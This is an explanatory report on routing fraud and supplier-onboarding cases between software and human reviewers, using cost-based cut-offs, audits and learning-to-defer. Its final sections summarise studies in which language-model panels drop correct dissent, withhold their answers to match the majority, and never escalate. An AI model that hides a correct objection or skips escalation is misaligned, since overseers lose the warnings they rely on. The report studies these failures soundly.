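Where the law leaves the choice open, an organisation has to decide which cases its software may settle alone and which go to a person. Some features of a case justify a review whatever its fraud score. For other cases, the organisation can set the range of scores that go to review by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of each kind of mistake. It also needs people to check some of the automatic decisions to find out whether they are as accurate as it assumed.

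### Triggers that apply whatever the score

There is still reason to escalate a case with a low score when the action is irreversible, the sum is large, a legal duty applies, evidence is missing, the kind of case is unfamiliar, or checks give conflicting results. In each situation, the score either leaves out something important or is less reliable than usual.

If a payment can't be reversed, mistakes have to be caught before the money is sent. Transfers through Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, settle in seconds and are final. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025. Most of the rest had already left the receiving account. But Pix handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, too many for people to review every irreversible payment. A workable rule is to review irreversible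 payments that also meet a rarer condition, such as being the first payment to a supplier's new bank account.

Payments above a set limit should be reviewed whatever their fraud score, because no score is precise enough for such large sums. If a review costs €40, reviewing a €2 million payment is worthwhile when the chance of fraud exceeds 1 in 50,000. A fraud model can't reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 5,000, so it is simpler to review every payment of that size. The limit should apply to the total paid to a supplier over a period such as 30 days. Otherwise a fraudster who knows the limit can avoid review by splitting the invoice.

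A legal duty to involve a person, such as the one EU banks will have from July 2027, applies even to an application that is almost certainly fraudulent.

Missing evidence can be hard to notice, because many models replace a blank field with a typical value and return an ordinary-looking score. The software should record which checks it completed and send the case to a reviewer if an essential one is missing. It can retry the check first, since a company register being offline for an hour is not a reason for review.

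A score is unreliable for a case unlike those in the model's training data. A model trained on domestic limited companies has little basis for scoring a foreign cooperative. The simplest safeguard is to list the countries, legal forms and payment types with too few past examples, and send those cases to a reviewer. Statistical measures of how unusual a case is can supplement the list. Neither method will catch a new type of fraud that looks like ordinary business.

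Before adopting a trigger, the organisation should count how many past cases would have met it. A buyer that wants to review every supplier with a foreign owner may find that half its suppliers have one.

### Deriving the cut-offs from costs

For cases that meet no trigger, let p be the probability of fraud, c the cost of a review, L the loss from approving a fraud and F the harm from refusing a legitimate case. If the reviewer always reaches the right answer, the expected costs are:

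- approve automatically: p × L
- refuse automatically: (1 − p) × F
- review: c

Let p be the probability that a case should be refused, c the cost of reviewing it, L the loss from wrongly approving it, and F the loss from wrongly refusing it. Automatic approval is cheaper than review when p is below c/L, and automatic refusal is cheaper than review when p is above 1 − c/F. A person should review cases between these two limits.

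Suppose that a review costs €40 (c), approving a fraudulent application costs €20,000 (L) and refusing a legitimate one costs €2,000 (F). The system should then approve applications automatically when the chance of fraud is below 0.2%, refuse them automatically when it is above 98%, and send the rest to review. The review range is wide because a review costs much less than either mistake. At a 1% chance of fraud, for example, approving an application costs €200 on average and refusing it costs €1,980. Few applications may fall in the review range, however, because fraud is rare and most may score below 0.2%.

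L differs from case to case, so the lower limit should too. For a €500 invoice the limit is 8%, because an 8% risk of losing €500 is an expected loss of €40, which is the cost of a review.

F is harder to set because it should include the harm to the person refused as well as the organisation's lost business, and few organisations have measured either. An organisation that never chooses F still implies a value for it through its cut-off. If no review is available, refusal has a lower expected loss than approval once p exceeds F/(L + F), so a single cut-off t implies that F/L = t/(1 − t). Using the cut-off of 0.051 that Alves and colleagues needed for a 5% false-positive rate means treating one missed fraud as being as bad as about 19 wrongful refusals. A manager who picks a false-positive rate because it looks tolerable makes the same kind of judgement, perhaps without realising it.

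### When reviewers are scarce

A cost of €40 covers the reviewer's time, but it is the right figure only if another reviewer is always available. When reviewers are scarce, taking one case means leaving another, so the cost of a review is the benefit of the one it displaces, which economists call a shadow price. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that shadow prices also give the best way to assign cases when each person or model can take only a fixed proportion of them. The rule subtracts a price from each one's expected accuracy on a case and picks the highest result. A good reviewer's price rises with the number of cases they would be assigned without it.

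An organisation can estimate the price in money, c, from its review capacity. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a month and has two reviewers, who each spend 120 hours a month on reviews. At 20 minutes per review, they can handle 720 cases, or 7.2% of applications. If the triggers account for 300 of these and random checks on automatic decisions for another 190, 230 reviews remain for the band, and the bank should use them where they prevent the largest expected losses. If the last of the 230 cases has a 2% chance of fraud, reviewing it prevents an expected loss of €400, so c is €400 rather than €40.

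The limits then become 2% and 80%. The system now approves a case with a 1.9% chance of fraud, accepting an expected loss of €380 that €40 of staff time could have prevented. This supports hiring a third reviewer. The shortage also harms honest applicants, because one in five people refused with an 80% chance of fraud is innocent.

The formula can also produce a harsh policy if F is too low. Suppose the bank counts only its own lost profit and sets F at €200. If c is €400, no case is worth reviewing, and the cheapest policy is to refuse everyone whose chance of fraud exceeds about 1%.

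Cut-offs should also change when staffing does. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated fraud screening on Pix under two rules. The fixed rule kept its cut-offs constant and blocked the highest-scoring payments outright, while the flexible rule sent fewer cases to analysts as their queue grew. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the flexible one. With three, they lost 32% and 31%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An organisation that copies a rule from a better-staffed competitor may therefore get much worse results.

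### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers miss frauds and refuse honest people. If a reviewer catches a share s of frauds and wrongly refuses a share e of legitimate cases, the expected cost of a review becomes:

c + p × (1 − s) × L + (1 − p) × e × F

Comparing this with the cost of each automatic decision gives new limits:

- approve automatically below (c + eF) / (sL + eF)
- refuse automatically above ((1 − e)F − c) / ((1 − e)F + (1 − s)L)

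Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the fraudster persuades the customer to make the payment, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. They found no public data for these rates, so the figures below are illustrative.

| Reviewer | Review cost | Approve below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | €40 | 0.2% | 98% |
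| Makes no mistakes | €400 | 2% | 80% |
| Catches 85%, wrongly refuses 3% | €40 | 0.6% | 38% |
| Catches 85%, wrongly refuses 3% | €400 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Catches 55%, wrongly refuses 3% | €40 | 0.9% | 17% |
| Catches 55%, wrongly refuses 3% | €400 | 4.2% | 14% |

The upper limit falls sharply because a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a wrongful refusal. But if the system refused automatically above 38%, 62 of every 100 people refused at that limit would be honest. The law would forbid this for many decisions about individuals, and an organisation that considered it acceptable should ask whether €2,000 covers the harm of a wrongful refusal. If F were €20,000, the limit would rise from 38% to 86%.

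It is often cheaper to improve the reviews. If a case has a 60% chance of being fraud and the reviewer misses 15% of frauds, the expected loss after review is €1,800. Spending another €200 to phone the real supplier would be worthwhile if it prevented most of those misses.

Reviewing more cases can let more attacks through. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this effect for computer-security alerts, assuming that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. When analysts reviewed 12% of alerts, the system caught 97.1% of attacks and acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When they reviewed every alert, it acted on only 0.7% of harmless events but caught only 88.5% of attacks.

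A reviewer's error rate can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If fraud reviewers changed as much, the approval limit for a reviewer who catches 85% of frauds at €40 a case would rise from about 2% to about 3.5% in one morning. Nobody would want to move the cut-offs that often, but the example shows that a single accuracy figure can be misleading.

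### When the score is not a probability

These limits are probabilities, so they work only if the score is calibrated to match real fraud rates. A model can rank cases well and still set the probability of fraud too high or too low.

Training on artificially balanced data is a common cause of inflated fraud scores. Suppose 1% of applications are fraudulent, and a developer discards legitimate ones until half the training set is fraud. An application with a true fraud probability of 2% then scores about 67%. If the bank applies the 80% refusal limit to these scores, it will refuse some applicants whose true fraud probability is about 4%.

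Fraud scores that are too low are also expensive. Suppose a model gives 10,000 applications a score of 0.1%, but 0.5% of them are fraudulent. The system approves them all and the bank loses €1 million to 50 frauds, whereas reviewing every application would have cost €400,000.

An organisation can test calibration by grouping cases by score, checking a random sample from each group and comparing each sample's fraud rate with its scores. It can then adjust the scores to match the observed rates. It should concentrate on the scores near its cut-offs, because a model that is accurate on average may be badly wrong there.

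AUC, the usual measure of a model's quality, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate case. It depends on the ranking of all cases, whereas the fixed rule acts only on the very highest scores, so AUC does not measure how well the rule works. When Zeimarani and colleagues removed the central bank's statistics about receiving accounts from their simulated model, its AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.99, but the share of victims' money that the rule flagged or blocked in time fell from 88% to 43%.

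In another test, random noise was added to the scores until many payments had the maximum score. The fixed rule could no longer separate these payments and blocked them all, including about 423,000 legitimate ones. The combined cost of fraud and wrongful blocks was 7.8 times the amount the fraudsters tried to take, so having no fraud controls would have been much cheaper.

### Why a good score does not justify automation

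Even a well-calibrated score is based on past cases. Deng, in a preprint of August 2026, argues that an organisation should separate two questions: how risky a case looks, and whether the organisation has enough recent evidence to let software decide such cases alone. His proposed framework, freshness-constrained audit capacity, uses diagnostic audits to answer the second question. In these audits, a person checks randomly chosen cases that the system would otherwise have decided alone.

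Auditing cases at random avoids the skew in complaint records. If every automatically approved case has the same chance of an audit, the fraud rate among audited cases is a fair estimate of the rate among all automatically approved cases, though it may still take weeks to obtain.

By then the evidence is old, and fraudsters may have changed their methods. Deng proves that no amount of past evidence can show that automatic approval is still safe without an assumption about change. Suppose two possible worlds have identical scores and audit results so far, but none of today's automatically approved cases is fraudulent in the first, and all of them are in the second. The organisation sees the same records in both worlds and so makes the same decision, although automatic approval is safe only in the first. To rule out the second world, it has to assume a limit on how fast fraud can change.

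The same is true of any forecast, including one about how well human reviewers will perform next month. The practical value of Deng's approach is that managers must state the assumption in advance and use it in the calculation. The framework lets software decide a group of cases only if:

upper estimate of the past error rate + (allowance for change per day × average age of the audits in days) ≤ the organisation's risk limit

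Suppose the limit is 2%, the upper estimate is 1.5% and the allowance is 0.03 percentage points a day. If the audits are 10 days old on average, the total is 1.8%, so automation may continue. If they are 20 days old on average, the total is 2.1%, and the cases go back to analysts. Pooling audits from a longer period gives a more precise estimate but raises their average age.

The framework tests many possible cut-offs for approval and blocking and picks the widest automatic ranges that pass. If none passes, every case goes to an analyst. If the two automatic ranges overlap, the framework switches off automatic blocking.

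Nobody can calculate the correct allowance from the scores alone. In one of Deng's simulations, where the true error rate was just above the limit, software wrongly received permission to decide in up to 4% of trials with the correct allowance, up to 61% with half that allowance and almost 100% with none. An allowance 50% too large nearly eliminated these mistakes, but almost no safe systems received permission.

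### How many audits are enough

The smallest useful sample comes from the case where the audits find no errors. If the true error rate were r, the chance of n audits finding none would be (1 − r)^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this chance must be no more than 5%, so n must be at least:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

A 2% limit requires 149 audits, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. If the allowance for change uses up half of the 2% limit, the audits have to show a rate below 1%, which requires 299 audits.

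These are minimums for a single test. If one of the audits finds a fraud, the 2% limit requires 236 audits instead of 149. Testing many cut-offs also raises the number, because one of them may pass by luck. With 40 possible cut-offs for each of the two automatic actions, Deng's method would need 390 error-free audits at the first decision date. A system that meets the limit can also fail a small test. If the true fraud rate is 1%, half the limit, 149 audits will find at least one fraud 78% of the time.

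A bank can manage these numbers, but many buyers cannot. Suppose a company approves 30 suppliers a week automatically and audits 10% of them. It would take almost a year to complete 149 audits and about 19 years to complete 2,995. By then the evidence would be too old to use. A buyer of that size cannot demonstrate a very low error rate from its own cases, so it should either review most new suppliers or limit payments to each automatically approved supplier.

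### What Deng's tests found

Deng tested the framework on three public datasets in time order, so that the system never used information from the future. Deng simulated the audits by choosing past cases at random and revealing their recorded labels after a delay, so the tests assume that auditors never make mistakes. The figures below also assume that fraud does not change over time.

| Dataset | Contents | Audit rate | Limit on fraud among approvals | Decided automatically | Reviewed, including audits |
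|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Online purchases | 10% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% |
| ULB-Worldline | Two days of European card payments | 20% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% |
| Elliptic++ | Bitcoin transactions labelled licit or illicit | 30% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns add up to more than 100% because analysts audit some of the cases that the system decides. Average fraud among the approved cases stayed below the limit in all three datasets, though only just in Elliptic++, at 1.93%. Automatic blocking never qualified on the online purchases or card payments.

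More auditing can reduce the total review workload. In a separate comparison on IEEE-CIS, analysts had to review 27.0% of cases at a 5% audit rate, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, there was too little evidence to automate as many cases as at 10%, and above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved. The best rate depends on the data and on how quickly results arrive. With no delay, the other two datasets had the lowest workload at a 20% audit rate.

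Some periods were also much busier than average. On ULB-Worldline, the mean workload was 46%, but analysts had to review everything in at least one period in twenty. The automated share also depended heavily on which cases were randomly selected for audit, ranging from about 33% to 96% across ten selections.

The allowance for a rising error rate had the largest effect on the share of decisions automated. When Deng assumed that the error rate could rise each day by 2.5% of the risk limit (0.05 percentage points), the automated share on IEEE-CIS fell from 84.4% to 5.4%. When the allowance was 10% of the limit per period, automation stopped on all three datasets.

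Deng had predicted the same outcome for a fourth dataset, BAF, which contains synthetic bank account applications, and fixed the test before running it. The prediction failed in all ten runs, and the system still decided 99.2% of cases automatically. The audits there were only one month old, so an allowance of 10% of the limit per month used only 10% of it. On IEEE-CIS, where evidence could be 15 days old, an allowance of 10% per day exceeded the limit. A company therefore can't copy another's allowance without checking how old its own evidence is.

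The new framework may not be worth its added complexity when fraud is stable. Deng also tested a simple alternative with fixed cut-offs set from earlier audits. It kept average fraud among approvals below the limit on all three datasets and needed fewer reviews than the framework on two of them, with a review rate of 29.1% instead of 46.0% on ULB-Worldline. The framework should do better when fraud changes, but these tests don't establish how often it would prevent a serious loss.

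Its most useful product may be the decision record. Deng gives this example from the first day of the IEEE-CIS test:

| Entry | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Approve at scores up to 0.0373; no automatic blocking |
| Evidence | 6,643 completed audits, which found 85 errors; average age 15.21 days |
| Risk calculation | Upper estimate 1.906%, allowance for change 0%, limit 2% |
| Decisions | 2,777 approved automatically, 490 sent to analysts |
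| Workload | 490 decisions and 308 audits, or 24.4% of 3,267 cases |
| Outcome, known only later | 41 frauds among the 2,777 approvals, or 1.48% |

A manager can use this record to check how narrowly the cut-off was permitted. The upper estimate is only 0.094 percentage points below the limit. Because the evidence is 15 days old, an allowance of more than about 0.006 points per day of age would have ruled out this cut-off.

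The record includes the number of frauds but not their value. On ULB-Worldline, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments. An organisation that cares about losses should therefore set a separate limit on fraud by value.

### Choosing the analyst as well as the case

The calculations so far treat reviewers as interchangeable. Learning-to-defer methods estimate whether the model or a particular analyst is more likely to be right about a case, and assign the case accordingly. If the model is 90% likely to be right about an application, Ana 85% and Ben 95%, Ben should get it. If Ben has no time left, the model should decide. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty might send the case to Ana, even though she is less likely than the model to be right.

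The FiFAR study of 2023 was an early attempt to test this on fraud. Because no large public dataset of real analysts' decisions existed, Alves and colleagues created 50 synthetic analysts, which are formulas that produce realistic-looking mistakes. They measured each method by a penalty that weighted missed frauds more heavily than wrongful refusals. The penalty for the model alone was 918. A simple method refused the highest-scoring 5% of applications and assigned the next highest to analysts at random. Its penalty was 753 when analysts could review 20% of cases and 746 when they could review 50%. This difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so more than doubling the review capacity made almost no difference. The extra reviews probably went to low-scoring applications with little fraud left to find.

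In the main scenarios, assigning cases based on each analyst's predicted mistakes gave worse results than assigning them at random. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to learn from. The method did better when the analysts followed simpler patterns, such as relying heavily on the model's score.

The successor study, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), had better results. It used teams of nine synthetic analysts, each given a fixed number of alerts. Its method, DeCCaF, finds the best allocation for a whole batch at once, so it can reserve skilled analysts for the cases where their skill matters most. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods, and did significantly better than the main competing method in five of six scenarios. In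 the sixth, it was no better than random assignment. When wrongful refusals carried very little weight, its predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance.

Neither study shows that real analysts would improve a bank's decisions. The 2024 study assumed that every analyst did better on average than refusing all the flagged applications, so part of the benefit of human review came from that assumption.

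More recent research addresses practical problems that the earlier studies left out. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to assign cases to several experts without training a separate assignment model. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people who make more mistakes as they tire, and sets upper and lower limits on their workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns while it operates but receives feedback late, and only for the cases it sent to a person.

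Mou and colleagues use an expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to send that expert the next case. Their method was more accurate than standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were again simulated. A fraud team would also struggle to supply a recent record, since it may not know for weeks whether a decision was right. Wu and colleagues included real people's answers in their tests, none of which involved fraud, and found that matching cases to each person's or model's strengths worked better than assigning them at random.

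A company that adopts such a system should also consider its effect on staff. Alves and colleagues warn that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and so appear to perform worse than the other analysts. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that the company can compare analysts fairly and see whether anyone's accuracy has changed.

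## What to do when only one check or reviewer objects

The cost calculations assume a single probability of fraud for each case, but a supplier application usually produces several findings, and often all but one are favourable. If the software approves every supplier that passes most of its checks, it will eventually pay one whose bank account belongs to somebody else.

This report uses "minority finding" as a working term, not a legal one, for an adverse finding that fewer than half of the checks, models or reviewers on a case have raised. An unresolved finding is one that no relevant evidence has yet confirmed or refuted. A finding can be one without being the other. Suppose three of five checks report bad press about a director, and all three rely on the same newspaper article. Most of the checks object, but the finding stays unresolved until someone establishes whether the article is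 about this director or a namesake. Suppose instead that only one check objects, because it doesn't recognise the account holder. That minority finding is resolved once the bank confirms that the holder is the supplier's parent company.

### One failed check out of five

Suppose a company called Tarn Pumps applies to supply a manufacturer. It passes the checks on registration, tax number, ownership and sanctions, but fails the bank-account check because the bank's records show a different holder for the account on the application. Suppose also that 1% of the companies that apply to this manufacturer are fraudulent.

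A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should change that 1%. It compares how often fraudulent and honest suppliers get the result:

likelihood ratio = share of fraudulent suppliers with this result / share of honest suppliers with this result

If 66.5% of fraudulent suppliers and 95% of honest ones pass the registration check, a pass has a ratio of 0.7 and slightly lowers the chance of fraud. If 40% of fraudulent suppliers and 1% of honest ones fail the account check, a failure has a ratio of 40 and raises the chance of fraud a lot. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

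The calculation uses odds. A 1% probability is odds of 1 to 99, and the buyer multiplies these by the ratio for each result. With 0.7 for each of the four passes and 40 for the failure:

(1/99) × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 40 = 0.097

The buyer converts the odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives about 9%. Counting suppliers gives the same answer. Among 100,000 applicants, about 78 fraudsters and 806 honest companies would pass these four checks and fail the fifth.

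Tarn Pumps therefore has about a 9% chance of being fraudulent, roughly nine times the average applicant's, but it is still probably honest. At the costs used earlier (€40 for a review, €20,000 for a missed fraud and €2,000 for a wrongful refusal), that chance is well inside the review band.

The ratio of 40 depends on how often honest suppliers fail the check. If 5% of them do, perhaps because many in this industry collect payment through a parent company, the ratio drops to 8 and the chance of fraud to about 2%. A buyer should estimate the ratio from its own past cases, and treat the estimate as a rough guess if there are only a few.

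### Why correlated checks are not separate votes

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the checks are independent among honest suppliers and among fraudulent ones, meaning that within each group, the result of one check doesn't help predict the result of another.

Suppose that all four passes rest on one record. A data vendor copies the company's entry from a register. The registration check reads the company's status in that entry, the tax check reads its number, the ownership check reads its owners, and the sanctions check screens the people it names. A fraudster who has borrowed a real company's details will pass all four together. After the first pass, the other three add nothing, so each has a ratio of 1:

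(1/99) × 0.7 × 40 = 0.283

The estimated chance of fraud is now about 22% because the buyer has stopped counting the same reassurance four times, not because anything about Tarn Pumps has changed.

Most checks are neither fully independent nor identical. The general rule is to measure each check's ratio among suppliers that passed the earlier ones:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among suppliers that passed A

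If each of the three later passes is slight evidence against fraud, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 instead of 1, the chance of fraud is about 17%.

Double counting can also exaggerate an objection. If two services query the same bank record and both report a mismatch, a system that multiplies the odds by 40 twice will produce 92% instead of 22%, although the buyer has learned only one fact.

Most buyers won't calculate these conditional ratios, but they can list the original source behind each check and group the checks that share one. A useful test is whether a single forged document or hacked email account could make several checks pass at once. Even the first pass does little to rule out a fraudster like Rimasauskas, whose Latvian company was real. If all four passes had a ratio of 1, the chance that Tarn Pumps is fraudulent would be 29%.

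### Four ways to treat the objection

| Treatment | Result for Tarn Pumps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Approved by four to one | Lets checks outvote another on a question they did not examine |
| Weighted evidence | 9% or 22% chance of fraud | Needs ratios that few buyers have measured |
| Automatic veto | Refused | Refuses mostly honest suppliers |
| Escalation until resolved | Waits until someone establishes who owns the account | Costs staff time and delays honest suppliers |

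Majority voting can improve accuracy when reviewers answer the same question independently. If five such reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. This result doesn't apply to the checks on Tarn Pumps, which answer different questions and may share a source. A company register doesn't record who owns a bank account, so four passes from it don't refute what the bank reported.

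Weighing the evidence is better because one strong result can count for more than several weak ones. But a vendor can outweigh almost any objection by splitting one register look-up into eleven "checks". Eleven passes at 0.7 each would cancel the failed account check and bring Tarn Pumps below the original 1%.

An automatic veto prevents this, but between 78 and 91 of every 100 suppliers it refuses for this pattern would be honest. A veto is appropriate when a confirmed finding makes the transaction illegal. For most other findings, it refuses a supplier when the finding justifies only an investigation.

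Escalating the finding until it is resolved means that someone must find out who owns the account. The answer can change the probability of fraud much more than the original checks did. Suppose an independent enquiry confirms the account for 95% of honest suppliers and only 5% of fraudulent ones. A confirmation would cut the probability from 22% to about 1.5%, while a failure to confirm would raise it to about 84%. Roughly one in six suppliers whose accounts were not confirmed would still be honest, which is a reason to let them explain before refusing them.

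### The case against chasing every objection

A lone objection is often wrong, and a buyer that fully investigates every one may leave its reviewers little time for other work. Suppose five independent checks each wrongly fail 3% of honest suppliers. About 14% of honest suppliers will then fail at least one check. With 20 checks, about 46% will. If 990 of 1,000 applicants are honest, five checks will lead to about 140 needless investigations, and 20 checks to about 450. A policy of stopping the case on any objection therefore becomes less workable as checks are added, even if every check is good.

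Formally requiring reviewers to resolve every objection delays honest suppliers, and overloaded reviewers may start to close objections without reading them. Defenders of majority voting can fairly argue that the requirement would create a lot of paperwork and uncover few real problems.

This is a good argument for sending only some objections to a person. Software can ask the supplier to correct a tax number with a missing digit, for instance. Some of the remaining objections are too weak to matter. An address mismatch with a likelihood ratio of 2 would leave a supplier like Tarn Pumps at about 1.4%, below the 2% limit that applied when reviewers were scarce.

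The argument for overriding a lone objection is much weaker when the finding, if true, would be enough to stop the approval. If the bank account belongs to someone other than the supplier, the buyer should not pay into it, however good the supplier's registration and tax records are. A sensible rule is to have a person resolve any such finding before approval, and to count weaker findings as evidence in the overall score. The buyer should decide in advance which checks belong in which group, because a manager who wants a particular supplier approved will be tempted to call an objection minor.

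### What happens to dissent in panels of language models

Some automated systems now ask several language models to assess a case, discuss it and vote. Researchers have tested what happens to a lone dissenting answer in such panels. The studies below used tasks with known answers, mostly from programming, mathematics, general knowledge and medicine. None used fraud or supplier cases, so their percentages shouldn't be used in onboarding calculations. The studies are more useful as evidence of how a review process can lose an objection.

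Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct, and ran the code to check. The models first judged alone, then judged again in each of three rounds after seeing the other six verdicts and short extracts of the reasoning behind them. On the 291 pieces of code for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of discussion and to 99.3% after three, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

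After the discussion, the panel members agreed more often, but their verdicts were no more reliable. Before it, at least one member had dissented on about two-thirds of the verdicts the panel got wrong. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous, so a rule that escalated split votes would have caught none of them.

Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity after discussion. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdict, unanimity rose by about 80% as much as in the full discussion. Showing them verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of the rise, and showing them random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69%. Asking a model to reconsider can therefore remove its objection before any discussion, so a system should save the first verdict before asking for another.

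Shu also tried replacing one model's vote with the result of a partial test of the code. Before the discussion, this corrected the majority's verdict in 8 of 2,037 substitutions, but afterwards it changed none. The corrections were few and came from only two pieces of code, so the experiment is better evidence that discussion removes the chance to correct an error than that this test is worth adding.

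The 291 cases were also easier than the rest, because Shu had to drop cases with unreadable verdicts, and models returned these more often on code that the panel disagreed about. In the first round on all 600 cases, the majority was right in 65.3% of the four-to-three splits and 85.5% of the other cases, so disagreement was a good sign of a doubtful case while it lasted.

Discussion can still rescue a group from a wrong majority if the members who disagree state their view. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, derive a limit on how much dissent can stay hidden. They define the withholding rate as the share of occasions on which a member whose own answer differs from the visible majority states the majority's answer instead. Discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if this rate is below:

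c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here a is the chance that a member who gives in publicly also adopts the majority's answer privately, and γ is the net rate at which visible dissent leads members to correct themselves. If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 55%. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%, because more of the people or models that should object have privately adopted the majority's answer.

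The researchers tested nine language models on a task in which each member of a team received only some of the clues. They measured a model's "private" answer by asking it separately and telling it that nobody else would see the reply, though they don't claim that this reveals what a model believes. Instructing models to answer honestly reduced withholding, while instructing them to value cohesion increased it and made discussion less helpful. But models that reason at length before answering stayed above the limit under every instruction, because their private answers also moved towards the majority. Telling reviewers to speak up may therefore not be enough if they have already seen what everyone else concluded.

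### How often the lone dissenter is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a lone dissenter was right among three models from different vendors. The models answered 1,754 questions independently and then debated each one for two rounds. They ended with a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%.

The dissenter was wrong about three times in four, so always following it would have been a bad policy. But majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions, and a perfect method for choosing between the majority and the dissenter would have been right on 84.3%. Whether a one-in-four chance that the dissenter is right justifies a review depends on what the review costs. It would easily justify a €40 review of a €20,000 risk. Lone objections about suppliers may be right less often, because fraud is rare.

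He and colleagues then tried to predict when to overturn the majority. They trained LightGBM, the decision-tree program that Alves and colleagues used for fraud scores, on 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and whether either side introduced new arguments. When this program overturned the majority, the dissenter was right 81.2% of the time. A language model that read the debates and chose a winner did more harm than good. According to Shu, only 42.7% of its interventions were correct.

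The better result warrants some caution. Eight of the 22 features came from another language model's assessment of the debate, so the method relies on language models more than it first appears to. The researchers also set a different cut-off for each set of questions, using questions whose answers they knew. A buyer that confirms three supplier frauds a year would have too few confirmed cases to set a cut-off this way.

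Another approach is to compare the evidence at the point of disagreement. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, which merges the models' lines of reasoning into a tree and finds the step where they diverge. Another model then compares the evidence for each branch at that step. In cases where the majority was wrong and a minority right, which majority voting always gets wrong, AgentAuditor picked the right answer 65.35% of the time on a set of school mathematics problems and 81.82% of the time on competition problems.

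Those percentages cover only cases that the researchers selected using the answer key. In live use, nobody knows in advance which majorities are wrong. Across all questions in the main tests, AgentAuditor improved on majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average, and its overall accuracy on the competition problems stayed below 25%. Finding the point of divergence is still useful for onboarding, because it turns a result of four passes and one failure into a question someone can investigate, such as who controls the account.

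A larger audit suggests that panels rarely check the source evidence again without help. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 runs of medical panels across six system designs. In 98.42% of cases, the models repeated their initial views during discussion instead of re-examining the evidence. In 28.76%, the final answer gave undue weight to a model's assigned role. A wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of all cases.

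An automated auditor made these counts. It raised 48 false alarms and missed six real failures when compared with medical experts' judgments on 400 sampled findings, so the true rates may be lower. The result about roles should still concern anyone who builds an onboarding panel with a model labelled "senior compliance officer", because the label gives that model no extra evidence.

### How much power an objection should have

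A reviewer with too much power can do as much damage as one everybody ignores. Ali (2026) tested this in *Who May Overrule the Agent?* with two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each task offered seven policy options. The right choice was the one with the best total result for everyone among those that respected a limit protecting one group. A reviewer received a proposed choice and the same information as the proposer.

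Under the first rule, the reviewer's recommendation always became the decision. Under the second, which Ali calls an evidence gate, it became the decision only if the reviewer filed a record correctly showing that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement respected it. Software checked the record against the data.

When the proposal was already correct, unrestricted reviewers spoiled 85 of 96 decisions with each of the two models. The gate spoiled none and kept all the successful repairs of proposals that had broken the limit.

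The gate did block useful improvements to proposals that respected the limit but weren't the best available. The first set of tasks had few such improvements to block, two of 96 with Qwen and six with Mistral. In a second set, about choosing public projects within a budget, the gate lowered the share of these proposals that ended at the best option by 51 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral. A strict gate therefore blocks many useful improvements when the reviewer is good at improving decisions that break no rule.

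Ali then let the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it, or escalate if it could not verify the comparison. Neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. The reviewers had all the information they needed, so escalation was never strictly necessary, but a designer still shouldn't assume that a model with an "escalate" option will use it.

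In supplier onboarding, a serious objection should be enough to pause an approval, but refusing the supplier should require evidence. This is safer than copying Ali's gate directly, which would be a mistake because the proposal stands if the objector can't prove the objection. If the proposal is to approve Tarn Pumps, the buyer would start paying while someone looked for proof. Ali suggests a similar approach but did not test it. The gate would handle verifiable violations, and other disputes would go to another vote, a person or a process that uses more resources.

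### When a true finding does not justify refusal

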